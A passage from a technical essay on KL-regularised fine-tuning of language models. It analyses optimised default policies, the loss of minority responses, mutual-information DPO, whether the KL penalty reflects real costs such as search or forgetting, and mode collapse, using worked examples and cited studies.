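until this reaches 1, at s = e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Below the threshold the default exaggerates the majority. It gives A a probability of 0.72 when 60% of users want A, and 0.93 when 70% do.

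The fixed 80/20 default earns slightly more reward than the optimised one, 0.814 against 0.800. The optimised default has the higher total score only because it reduces the penalty by 0.063 nats. Switching to it loses each B-user 0.405 of reward and gains each A-user 0.084. This is an improvement only if the reduction in divergence is worth the lost reward, so a developer who cares only about users' rewards should prefer the fixed default here.

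The optimised default is also fragile. If the user base later shifts to equal shares, always giving A is worth 0.500, less than either alternative in the table.

### Which responses disappear

There is a simple test for whether a response has a place in the best default. Move a small probability ε from the rest of the default to response y. For each input, this multiplies Z(x) by 1 + ε(exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) − 1). The change raises the average of log Z(x), and so the value of the objective, only if

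E_x[ exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) ] > 1

With the default entirely on A and 80% A-users, the left-hand side for B is 0.8/e + 0.2e, or 0.838, so B stays out.

More generally, suppose each kind of user values its own response more than the other by Δ. The minority's response then survives only if the minority's share exceeds 1/(1 + exp(Δ/β)). If 1% of users have the need, Δ must be more than 4.6β, and if one user in 10,000 has it, Δ must be more than 9.2β. A small group therefore loses its answer completely unless its need is strong enough. That could be a reasonable way to allocate a scarce resource, but it is harsh if the reward model scores a vital answer only slightly above a common one.

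Economists know this effect from rational inattention, the study of how people choose when learning about their options has a cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) defines the consideration set as the options that a person might choose, and notes that a mutual-information cost can leave some options out of it. In a close parallel to the example, *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) takes two actions with symmetric payoffs and raises the probability that one of them is right. Above a threshold probability, the decision-maker never takes the other action, and a higher attention cost lowers that threshold.

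The consideration set can be very small. The objective depends on the default only through one number, Z(x), for each input, so with n inputs, some optimal default uses at most n responses. If a prompt comes from two kinds of user, for example, two responses are enough. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves similar limits for broader classes of information cost. Fine-tuning with a fixed reference model preserves that model's relative proportions among equally good paraphrases, but an optimised default can drop all but one of them without losing value.

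Optimising the default also favours compromise answers. If A-users and B-users are again equal in number and both reward a third response, C, with 0.65, then always giving C is worth 0.65. This beats 0.620, so A and B both disappear, even though the mean reward falls from 0.731 to 0.65. Genewein and colleagues present the same effect as a strength and call it abstraction. In their example, a shop's system sees what a customer has bought and recommends another product. The ideal companion product (such as a sleeve for a laptop) is worth 3, the best-seller in the category 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader group 1.6. At a resource parameter of λ = 1.3, the system recommends the category's best-seller for all but three of the purchases. With fewer resources, it would treat even more customers alike.

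Some evidence suggests that people economise in this way. Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, asked eleven participants to judge the roundness of an ellipse hidden among moving dots. A correct answer earned 1 point if the participant chose among twelve narrow categories, 0.8 points for six wider ones, and 0.6 points for three very wide ones. The researchers made the ellipse harder to see and cut the response time from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds. Participants adjusted the precision of their answers to the resources they had, broadly as the theory predicts, but they were not fully efficient.

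Raising β has opposite effects under the two kinds of default. With a fixed 80/20 reference, a very large β brings every user back to 80/20, so B-users still get B a fifth of the time. With an optimised default and 80% A-users, B-users get B 47% of the time at β = 0.5 and never at β = 1. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) gives conditions on the penalty coefficient under which the best controller for a simple physical system is deterministic and ignores the system's state. A larger coefficient on an entropy bonus, by contrast, typically makes behaviour more random.

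Starting from a default of 80% A and 20% B, with 80% A-users, the alternating procedure reduces B's share to 14.8%, 11.2% and 8.7% in its first three rounds, and to less than 1% after fourteen. If a developer rounds the share down to zero at that point, no later round can restore B, whatever reward it earns. A developer can prevent this by building the default from 90% of the learned marginal and 10% of the original reference model. This adds at most 0.105 nats to the average divergence for a given policy, since the mixture gives every response at least 0.9 times its marginal probability. In the example, the mixed default is 98% A and 2% B, and the value falls only from 0.800 to 0.797. B remains available, but B-users still get it only 5% of the time.

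### What counts as the input?

The example fixes the prompt and varies the user. If the theory were applied literally to a language model, however, the prompt would be part of the input, and the default would be a single distribution of answers to every question. Most of its responses to a question about French geography would therefore be irrelevant, such as recipes or computer code.

A policy that answers questions correctly must diverge far from a default that ignores the question. Suppose a million equally common questions each have a different right answer. A single default can give each answer a probability of only one in a million, so always answering correctly means a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, for each question. If the reference model instead reads the question and gives the right answer half the time, the divergence is 0.693 nats. A default that ignores the situation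 makes sense when the same few actions are useful in many situations, as they are for a shop with a short list of products, but whole responses to different questions have little in common.

The alternative is to let the default depend on the question x and to average only over what else the model knows, such as who is asking or what the task is. Call this u. The chain rule for mutual information gives

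I(X, U; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(U; Y | X)

The left-hand side is the average divergence from the best default that depends on neither x nor u. If the default can depend on the question, only the last term remains, which is the information, in nats, that the response gives about the user once the question is known. The choice of input variable therefore determines which information the policy can use without a divergence penalty. The 2019 work on information asymmetry in reinforcement learning makes a similar choice by hiding part of the agent's information from a learned default.

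A mutual-information penalty on u alone is also useful in its own right. Enami and Kashima note that the mutual information between state and action measures how much an observer who sees only the action can learn about the state. If u is a user's private history, the penalty limits how much a response reveals about that history. The penalty also limits how far a model can tailor its answers to the opinions of the person asking.

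But if the default can see everything that the policy sees, the mutual information is zero for any policy, because the best default is the policy itself. The penalty vanishes and the optimal policy maximises reward alone. In the four-response example with one kind of user, the optimised default always gives D, at every value of β. If D's reward of 3 is an error and people value it at 0, the true average is 0, compared with 0.884 for the policy tilted from the ordinary reference at β = 1.

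Averaging over users does not solve this problem. If the reward model overrates D for every kind of user, a default that always gives D has no mutual information and incurs no penalty. An optimised default penalises differences between users but does not protect against an error that affects all of them. Protection against a faulty reward has to come from something other than that reward, so a default optimised for it does not provide that protection.

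### Does pretraining produce such a default?

A reference model conditions on the prompt, and pretraining brings it close to a marginal over writers. Suppose many writers could have continued a text x, each in their own way. Pretraining adjusts the model q to minimise the average of −log q(y | x) over the continuations they actually wrote. This average equals a constant plus KL(m || q), where m is now the average of the writers' own distributions given x. An ideal predictor therefore matches m, and by the proof above it is the best single default for that population of writers.

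Hubinger and colleagues' account of pre-trained models contains half of this argument, since a predictor that infers who might be writing also has to average over the possibilities. They use the idea to ask what a prompt or a reward selects, not to justify the model as a decision-maker's default. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply the mutual-information objective to language models, but describe pretraining only as a source of general knowledge and don't say that it yields an optimal prior.

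The argument has two gaps. First, the people who wrote the training text are not the people who use the model. If 80% of writers gave A and half of users want B, the predictor learns 80/20 and the value is 0.580, when 0.620 was possible. Further training on examples of good answers changes the population to the writers of those examples, who may still differ from users. Second, the average is over what the writers did, but the theory requires an average over what the tuned policy will do. The two can differ greatly if few writers were good at the task.

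Even with the right population, prediction is only half of the optimisation. It finds the best default for existing behaviour but does not then change the behaviour to suit that default. This protects minority behaviour. If 80% of writers always give answer A and 20% always give B, an ideal predictor learns exactly that 80/20 split, whereas jointly optimising the default and the behaviour from the same starting point eliminates B.

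A developer could measure how close a reference model is to the best default by putting the same question to the tuned model on behalf of many kinds of user, averaging its response probabilities, and estimating the divergence of that average from the reference model. This divergence is the mismatch between the reference and the best default. The rest of the penalty is mutual information between the kind of user and the response, which no other default given only the question could reduce for the same policy. Replacing the reference would gain little if most of the penalty were mutual information. If most of it were mismatch, the tuned model would be making much the same change for everyone. A better default could then avoid that part of the penalty, but the developer would first have to know that the change was an improvement and not an error the reward model makes across users.

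### Learned defaults in reinforcement learning

Experiments with learned defaults come mainly from games and simulated robots. In *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) trained agents on 19 Atari games. Their agent uses a running average of its own action probabilities as the default. They compared it with soft Q-learning, whose entropy bonus amounts to a uniform default, and with a deep Q-network, a standard agent with no penalty for departing from a default.

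After 50 million steps, the median score of the agent with a learned default was about 30% higher than that of soft Q-learning and 50% higher than that of the deep Q-network. Grau-Moya and colleagues also compared each agent's best score during training, though they admit this measure is not robust. The agent with a learned default won in 11 games, soft Q-learning in five and the deep Q-network in three. To test whether the benefit came only from better exploration, they had soft Q-learning explore with the learned default on eight of the games while keeping a uniform default in its value estimates. This helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from using the learned default in the value estimates.

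The same researchers warn that if an action is useful once but harmful most of the time, the learned default may give it so little probability that the agent never tries it. They suggest mixing in some uniform exploration. In a small grid world where the agent had to make one particular move exactly once, their agent did about as well as the others. But the penalty in their grid worlds shrank steadily during training, until the agent was maximising almost nothing but reward. A default that matters only early on can speed up learning without determining the final behaviour, so this result provides little evidence about whether rare actions survive a lasting penalty.

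Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the method to continuous movements in a robot simulator. Their agent was competitive with other methods of the time, and it controlled a four-legged robot better than soft actor-critic, a leading method with an implicitly fixed default. They also explain that the theory is harder for sequences of decisions because the policy affects which states the agent visits, and therefore the weights in its own marginal. The guarantee for single decisions then no longer applies directly. Their analysis assumes a distribution of states that does not depend on the policy.

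In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained agents with a learned default on sequences of 20 related grid worlds, with 100 attempts at each before the hazards moved. Agents with a stronger penalty lost less when the world changed, since they had relied less on the details of the old one, but they also ended with lower scores in each world. The experiment varied the strength of the penalty, so it does not show that a learned default adapts better than a good fixed one.

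These results support learning a default policy rather than assuming a uniform one. That is hardly in dispute for language models, where the relevant comparison is with a pre-trained reference model that already favours plausible responses. The Atari setting also differs in that agents choose from a handful of recurring actions and train on the game's own score, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible responses and usually trains on a proxy reward.

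### Mutual-information DPO

Tutunov and colleagues apply the idea directly to preference training. They start from the mutual-information objective, with a prior ζ(y) that does not depend on the prompt, and follow the derivation of DPO. The result is DPO's loss with the reference model replaced by ζ. For a prompt x with preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂, it is

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / ζ(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / ζ(y₂)] )

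They then show that particular choices of ζ reproduce eight existing methods. Setting ζ to the reference model gives ordinary DPO. Multiplying the reference model by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer gives R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers.

All these priors depend on the prompt, although the derivation assumes a prior that does not. The penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses only when the same prior ζ is used for every prompt. If ζ can depend on the prompt x, optimising it makes it equal to the policy, and the penalty vanishes. DPO instead fixes ζ, so its penalty is an ordinary KL divergence.

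Several of the priors are even stranger. The one that reproduces SimPO contains the model being trained and depends on whether a response won or lost its comparison. It is hard to call this a prior in either the Bayesian or the decision-theoretic sense, since no one could act from it before seeing the comparison. The derivation also treats ζ as fixed while solving for the best policy, but this prior changes with every update.

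The unification is also less informative than it seems. Once the prior ζ may depend on the prompt and the model, it covers every loss that compares two responses through the difference of their scores, f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂). Choosing ζ proportional to π(y | x) exp(−f(x, y)/β) makes β times the log-ratio of π to ζ equal to f plus a term that is the same for both responses and so cancels. The framework can organise such methods, but it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

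Tutunov and colleagues also argue for optimising the prior ζ together with the policy π. The joint minimum of the loss can't be higher than the minimum for any fixed prior, since one could always choose that prior. This is correct, but a lower minimum does not make the resulting policy better. The loss depends only on the ratio of π to ζ, so one can lower it by changing ζ without changing π.

For example, suppose the model gives C and D their original probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and raters prefer D. If the prior equals the model, the loss at β = 1 is log 2, or 0.693. Reducing the prior's probability for D to 0.005 and moving the difference to A raises the log-ratio for D to log 10 and lowers the loss to 0.095, but the model's responses do not change. A prior that ignores the prompt leaves nearly as much freedom to lower the loss this way, because most long responses in a preference dataset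 occur with only one prompt.

This adjustment also moves the prior in the wrong direction. Under the reward objective, the best prior is as close to the policy as possible, but the DPO loss falls if the prior gives preferred responses less probability than the policy does and rejected responses more. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy to the prior, so optimising the prior can make that reward fit the preferences without changing the policy.

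A version closer to the theory would start by choosing an input variable, such as the user. It would then alternate between setting the prior for each prompt to the policy's marginal over users and minimising the loss over the policy with the prior held fixed. One could compare its responses with those of ordinary DPO, separately for common and uncommon kinds of user. Tutunov and colleagues describe their paper as a work in progress and plan extensive experiments, but report none.

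## Does the KL term measure a cost that anyone pays?

Optimising the default policy lowers the average KL divergence, which is worth doing only if divergence has a drawback for someone. On the bounded-rationality view it does, because every nat of divergence uses up a scarce resource. But a tuned model does the same amount of computation per token as its reference model. It may even do less overall, since a model trained to give one-word replies can diverge greatly from its reference and finish sooner.

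A literal reading of the penalty therefore requires another resource that can be measured without mentioning KL and is used up at a constant rate per nat. The "as if" reading needs no such resource, because it claims only that the model behaves as if it were using one up. Candidates for the literal reading are search while answering, the work of training, and abilities that the model loses.

### Search at answering time

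The filter from the section on Bayesian inference is called rejection sampling, and it samples from the tilted policy without any training. If r_max is the highest possible reward, the filter accepts a response with average probability Z exp(−r_max/β), so one answer takes exp(r_max/β)/Z draws on average. The table gives the figures for the four-response example.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | exp(KL) | Average draws per answer |
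|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.655 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Towards 0 | 2.996 | 20 | 20 |

Each draw takes real computation, because a computer has to generate and score it, and a better filter cannot reduce the expected number of draws. If a procedure draws responses one after another from the reference model and returns one of them, its probability of returning y, π(y), is at most the expected number of times y appears. That number is π_ref(y) times the expected number of draws, so the expected number of draws is at least π(y)/π_ref(y) for every response y. At β = 1 the largest ratio is 5.9, for D, and rejection sampling needs exactly that many draws on average.

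KL is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of draws. The difference is (r_max − E[r])/β, where E[r] is the tilted policy's average reward. This gap can be large. At β = 10 the KL is only 0.004 nats, but sampling from the tilted policy takes about a quarter more draws than sampling from the reference.

The gap disappears when the reward is all-or-nothing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that rejection sampling then gives the policy closest to the reference, in KL, among all those that always succeed. If the reference succeeds with probability z, this smallest divergence is log(1/z), by the closed form in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), and rejection sampling takes 1/z draws on average. For a success rate of one in 1,000, that is 6.9 nats and 1,000 draws. Each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by e but adds only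 β to the penalty in the objective.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the best of a fixed number of draws. Suppose ties never occur, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. That response wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the formula that Gao and colleagues used for the divergence,

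log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt. It overstates the divergence when a few responses hold much of the probability. In the example, best-of-100 answers D 99.4% of the time and has a divergence of 2.95 nats, and no larger n can take it past 2.996.

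*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the density of best-of-n with that of the tilted policy. Setting n u^(n−1) equal to exp(r/β)/Z shows that they coincide when the reward is β(n − 1) log u plus a constant, and rejection sampling then also takes n draws on average. For other rewards, best-of-n gets somewhat less reward for the same KL. In the example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.713 at 0.566 nats, while the tilted policy at β = 1 has 1.763 at 0.531 nats. However, best-of-4 takes four draws, and rejection sampling from the tilted policy takes 5.9 on average.

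Some variants come closer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses and keeps the best. At equal average reward, this method's divergence is almost the same as the tilted policy's. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Methods of this kind work only if the reference model gives high-reward responses enough probability, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* approximates the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt. Even with a pool that large, the new weights can diverge from equal weights by at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

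All these methods choose among complete responses. Gottwald and Braun point out that the resources a decision uses depend on the search process. They contrast eliminating options one by one with repeatedly halving a sorted list. To find one item among 1,024, one-by-one elimination takes about 512 checks on average and halving takes ten. The KL divergence from a uniform default is 6.93 nats in both cases.

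Language offers a similar shortcut. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the reference model gets each step right half the time. A policy that always gets every step right is 13.9 nats from the reference model. Drawing whole solutions until one is correct takes about a million attempts. But if a checker can judge each step as it appears, the model can redraw only the failed steps and finish in 40 step draws on average. The effort is proportional to KL only in this second procedure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reports a smaller saving from choosing the best continuation block by block, which generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller.

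The literal reading is therefore strongest for search, but the usual formula rarely gives the right amount of work. For whole responses, KL is a lower bound on the logarithm of the work. Work can be counted per nat of KL only when the search can check its progress, and the checker also takes resources.

### Does training pay for the search in advance?

A perfectly tuned model needs one draw per answer, while the rejection sampler at β = 1 needs 5.9. Fine-tuning can therefore amortise the search, because work done once in training reduces the draws needed for each later answer. Counting only draws, a training run that uses a million of them has saved that many after about 206,000 answers. If the model generalises, it also answers prompts that nobody searched in training.

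The KL term describes this cost poorly. An amortised cost per answer shrinks as the model answers more questions, whereas β KL(π || π_ref) is the same whether the model answers ten questions or a billion.

When the reward is all-or-nothing, the divergence still helps predict how much work training takes at the start. If the reference model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the first success takes 1,000 draws on average. Until then, every response has the same reward, so there is nothing to learn from. After the first success, the divergence predicts the work less well, because each successful update makes the next success easier to find.

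Theory doesn't give a simple law here either. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the number of interactions a learner needs to get within ε of the best penalised value can grow in proportion to 1/ε. By the identity in the first section, ε is β times the learner's divergence from the tilted policy. It therefore measures how close the learner must get to the tilted policy, not how far the tilted policy is from the reference.

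Training that uses more computation can even leave a model closer to where it started. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to follow instructions using two methods, each with two passes through the data. In the first, the initial model wrote five responses per prompt, and training imitated the correct ones. In the second, GRPO, the current model wrote five new responses per prompt on each pass. GRPO therefore generated about twice as many responses, but it ended 2.6 nats from the initial model, while the imitation run ended 52.4 nats away, measured by KL(π_ref || π), the reverse of the usual penalty. Two runs on the same data with different learning rates can also finish at very different distances, even though they use the same amount of computation.

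I know of no result that would let a developer calculate the computing bill from the KL divergence, and these cases suggest why there may not be one.

### Abilities lost in training

Training a model on one task often damages its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This harms the people who relied on the old abilities. *RL's Razor* makes the strongest case that KL measures this harm.

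Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For GRPO, they rewarded only success or failure and used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. Scores on these benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved under GRPO, but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on maths.

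The test of what predicts forgetting used a network small enough to train many times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies were equally accurate. A quadratic curve in KL(π_ref || π), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for the divergence in the direction that fine-tuning penalises, and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the parameters had moved. For the language models, the R² for KL(π_ref || π) was 0.71. The 0.96 that Lambert quotes in his textbook comes from the small network.

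In an experiment that went beyond correlation, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point, then trained it on those labels with supervised fine-tuning. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

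Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the reference model because it reweights responses the model itself generates. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model towards any correct answers its examples contain. Suppose C and D are both correct. The policy nearest to the reference that always succeeds gives C 75% of the time and D 25%, at a KL of 1.609 nats. Always answering D is just as accurate, but adds 1.386 nats by moving probability from C to D. If forgetting increases with KL, this extra movement causes more forgetting without improving accuracy.

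Later work has found a much less regular relation. Chen and colleagues also saw less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. Their figures also imply rates of forgetting per nat that are too different for a single β to represent. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after moving 3.0 nats in one run, or 4.7 points per nat. Llama-3.2-1B lost 24 points after moving 1,255 nats in another, or 0.02 points per nat.

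*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the KL of a model's outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and looks for the cause in damage to the model's circuits. But *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports a link, because it found that the safety and helpfulness of tuned models fell as further fine-tuning took them away from their starting point.

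A possible reason for the disagreement is that the researchers measure KL on the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent tasks, and found serious forgetting even with reinforcement learning. GRPO's KL penalty, which applies only to prompts from the current task, did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

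B √(K/2)

where B is the range of the reward and K is the divergence of the new policy from the old one on the old task's prompts, averaged under the old policy. Divergence on new prompts can stand in for K only if the two sets of prompts are similar. The guarantee is also weak at a distance. For a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of two nats already permits the loss of everything.

The explanation based on the model's own responses is also disputed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that for robot models, training on these responses is not enough without a large pre-trained model and a method that adjusts few parameters. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can cause very little forgetting. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points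 and preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Training on the model's own responses still had an advantage on bar-exam questions.

These results needn't contradict the link with KL, because the gentler runs may also have stayed closer to the starting model. But Joshi and colleagues found that neither parameter movement nor the loss on the new task predicted severe forgetting. Most of the decline was on tasks where the model had to write out an answer, and multiple-choice scores fell less, so the model may still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost but express it less well.

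Forgetting is a real cost, and KL is sometimes a useful gauge of it, but that does not make the KL term a literal price. The objective applies the same penalty β to every nat, whereas even the quadratic curve in *RL's Razor* implies that the damage per nat changes with distance. The cost also depends on what the developer wants from the model. A developer who wants a model only for maths may not mind if it forgets how to write poetry, and would then have no reason on this account to penalise the change.

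### How researchers measure the cost in people

The same formula more plausibly describes effort in people, because experimenters can vary a resource directly, as Schach and colleagues did with reaction time. They measured how often each participant made each movement and calculated from this how much information the participant had used.

A person's default is harder to observe. In principle, researchers could give people no time to think and record what they do, but Schach and colleagues note that people may then fail to respond at all. Researchers therefore usually infer the default from behaviour or assume that people have adapted it perfectly to the task. With a language model, anyone who has the reference model can query its probabilities, but the time limit has no obvious counterpart.

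An older finding comes closer to a price per nat. In the psychologist W. E. Hick's experiments on choice, average reaction time rose roughly in a straight line with the information needed to settle the response. Wu and Sims build on this by predicting the reaction time in a situation s as

RT(s) = RT₀ + m KL(π(· | s) || p)

where p is the agent's default and m is the time each nat takes. Their simulated agents react faster when the information penalty is stronger, but this follows from the definition. They set m to 1 arbitrarily, and did not estimate it from anyone's reaction times.

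For a deployed language model that answers in a fixed number of tokens, m is about zero. For a rejection sampler, time rises with KL, but the increase is closer to exponential than linear. Neither case has the linear relationship between time and KL that makes the theory plausible for people.

Fitting the formula to behaviour cannot show whether the KL term measures a real cost to either kind of agent. The first section showed that any policy the reference model does not rule out is optimal for some reward. An observer who is free to choose the reward can therefore explain the policy with any coefficient on the KL term.

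### What measurement would decide

A developer could test directly whether KL measures forgetting by training many copies of a model to the same score on a new task but to different divergences, using a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used to hold KL at a target. The developer would record each copy's loss on old tasks, then repeat the experiment with other training methods and other new tasks. If a fixed β times KL measures the forgetting, loss on old tasks should rise in a straight line with KL, with the same slope each time. If the slope changed with the method, KL would not capture everything that causes forgetting. If it changed only with the task, each task would need its own β.

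The additivity condition behind KL gives a more specific prediction. If KL measures the damage, then in the four-response example, narrowing the last three responses to D (2.303 nats) should do 3.3 times as much damage as ruling out A (0.693 nats). The quadratic fit in *RL's Razor* is some evidence against this, though that experiment was not designed to test it.

The measurement is easier for search, because one can count draws or tokens. A developer who filters responses at answering time could use the count to work out how many draws or tokens each improvement in reward takes, and could use that figure instead of the KL term. For a model that has already finished training, the count is the same however far the model has diverged from the reference model. Only the "as if" reading of the KL term then remains, although errors in the reward may still justify a penalty.

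## Should the model spread its answers or settle on the best?

The bounded-rationality and Bayesian readings differ on why a tuned model should give different answers to the same prompt, even though it faces no penalty for deliberation when it answers. On the bounded-rationality reading, the answers vary because the search stopped once the gain from going further no longer justified the penalty. Without the penalty, the decision-maker would settle on the best response. On the Bayesian reading, the tilted policy is the posterior, so the variety is part of the target. A policy that settles on one response has gone past that target and therefore has a lower evidence lower bound than the posterior.

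Both readings give D a probability of 29% in the four-response example at β = 1. They part over what a developer should do with a free procedure that always finds the highest-reward response. On the bounded reading, the developer should use it, and the expected reward rises from 1.763 to 3. On the Bayesian reading, the developer should leave it alone unless new evidence justifies a sharper posterior. (Taking the tuned model's most probable response is not such a procedure. At β = 1 that response is C.)

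### A dispute under a forum post

Korbak and colleagues argued in an online post based on their paper that a language model should spread its answers. They said nobody would want a model to generate only one text, even if that text really were the best and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, but several readers disagreed.

One commenter argued that the right policy often has zero entropy, meaning that it gives the same response every time. The commenter reasoned that the best action isn't random, so a model should give whichever output looks best given its beliefs. The commenter considered staying close to web text more of a hack, and wanted developers who need diverse samples to build diversity into the reward.

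The same commenter granted that randomness helps a model that makes several attempts and can't remember the earlier ones. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, and there is a 60% chance that it's the first. With a single attempt, the model should always use the first method. With two attempts and no memory, always using the first method still succeeds only 60% of the time. Choosing it with probability 0.6 on each attempt succeeds 76% of the time, which is the best any fixed probability can do. But a model that remembers its first attempt can always succeed by switching methods if that attempt fails. The commenter's proposed reward has this effect because the model earns it for solving the problem given that its previous attempts failed.

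An ordinary reward gives a model no reason to spread its answers, because no mixture of responses has a higher expected reward than the best single one. Spreading them is strictly better only if the developer uses a reward that depends on several responses together, or adds a term, such as entropy or KL divergence, that is not a simple average over responses.

A second commenter, who broadly disagreed, wanted the tuned model to be a conditional of the original one and doubted that people will ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth. If they never do, staying close to existing text is an important protection against bad feedback. It is also a principled aim for anyone who wants the model to predict the world well.

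These positions are more compatible than they look. Conditioning the reference model on "the reward is 3" gives a policy that always answers D, so a conditional distribution can have zero entropy. But conditioning can't change the relative odds of responses that meet the condition equally well. If A and D both qualify, A stays ten times as probable as D. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the reference model's odds are worth preserving.

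### Ten to one at every β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's concentration on a few responses as a defect. The researchers want all high-reward responses to have a high probability. They show that under common settings, even a developer with unlimited computing who solved the penalised problem exactly would get a policy without this property.

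One such setting is training on problems with checkable answers, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so if A and D were both correct, A would be ten times as probable as D. Lowering β makes wrong answers less probable but doesn't change that ratio.

Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two responses have the same reference probability but their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes e^100 (about 10^43) times as probable as the other. Learned reward models will often score two good answers that far apart for no important reason.

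When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, the two are equally probable at exactly one β, which equals the difference in reward divided by the log of the reference odds. For C and D, this β is 1/log 3, or 0.91. In an example from the same paper, the more common response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, so they are equally probable at a β of about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the more common response is still slightly more probable. At β = 0.10, the rarer one is nearly twice as probable as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as probable. This β is different for each pair of responses, so no single value can make the responses in every pair equally probable.

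Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref || π) gives a different family of optimal policies,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. (This form assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward.) With β = 1 and Λ = 3.09, it yields the policy that training with K3 in the loss reached in the four-response example. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds.

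*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of variety under GRPO to the "mode-seeking" tendency of minimising KL(π || π*), in which training reinforces the first good solution it finds. It recommends approximating the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* || π). Against this common intuition, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode-seeking is a problem for restrictive families of distributions, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible policy can match the target π* by minimising either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of direction. This is true at the optimum, but training may never reach it.

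### Full support is not diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal version of the claim that the KL penalty prevents collapse. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and the paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. The first part is correct, but a policy can give every action some probability and still put almost all of it on one action.

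| β | Responses with nonzero probability | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (reference model) | 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 4 | 66% |
| 1 | 4 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.03% |

At β = 0.1 all four responses are still possible, but the model gives something other than D only about once in 7,300 answers, so a user would probably not notice the difference from a model that always answers D. The penalty prevents exact collapse at any positive β, whereas an optimised default can remove a response. The remaining usable variety depends on the reference probabilities and on the size of the rewards relative to β.

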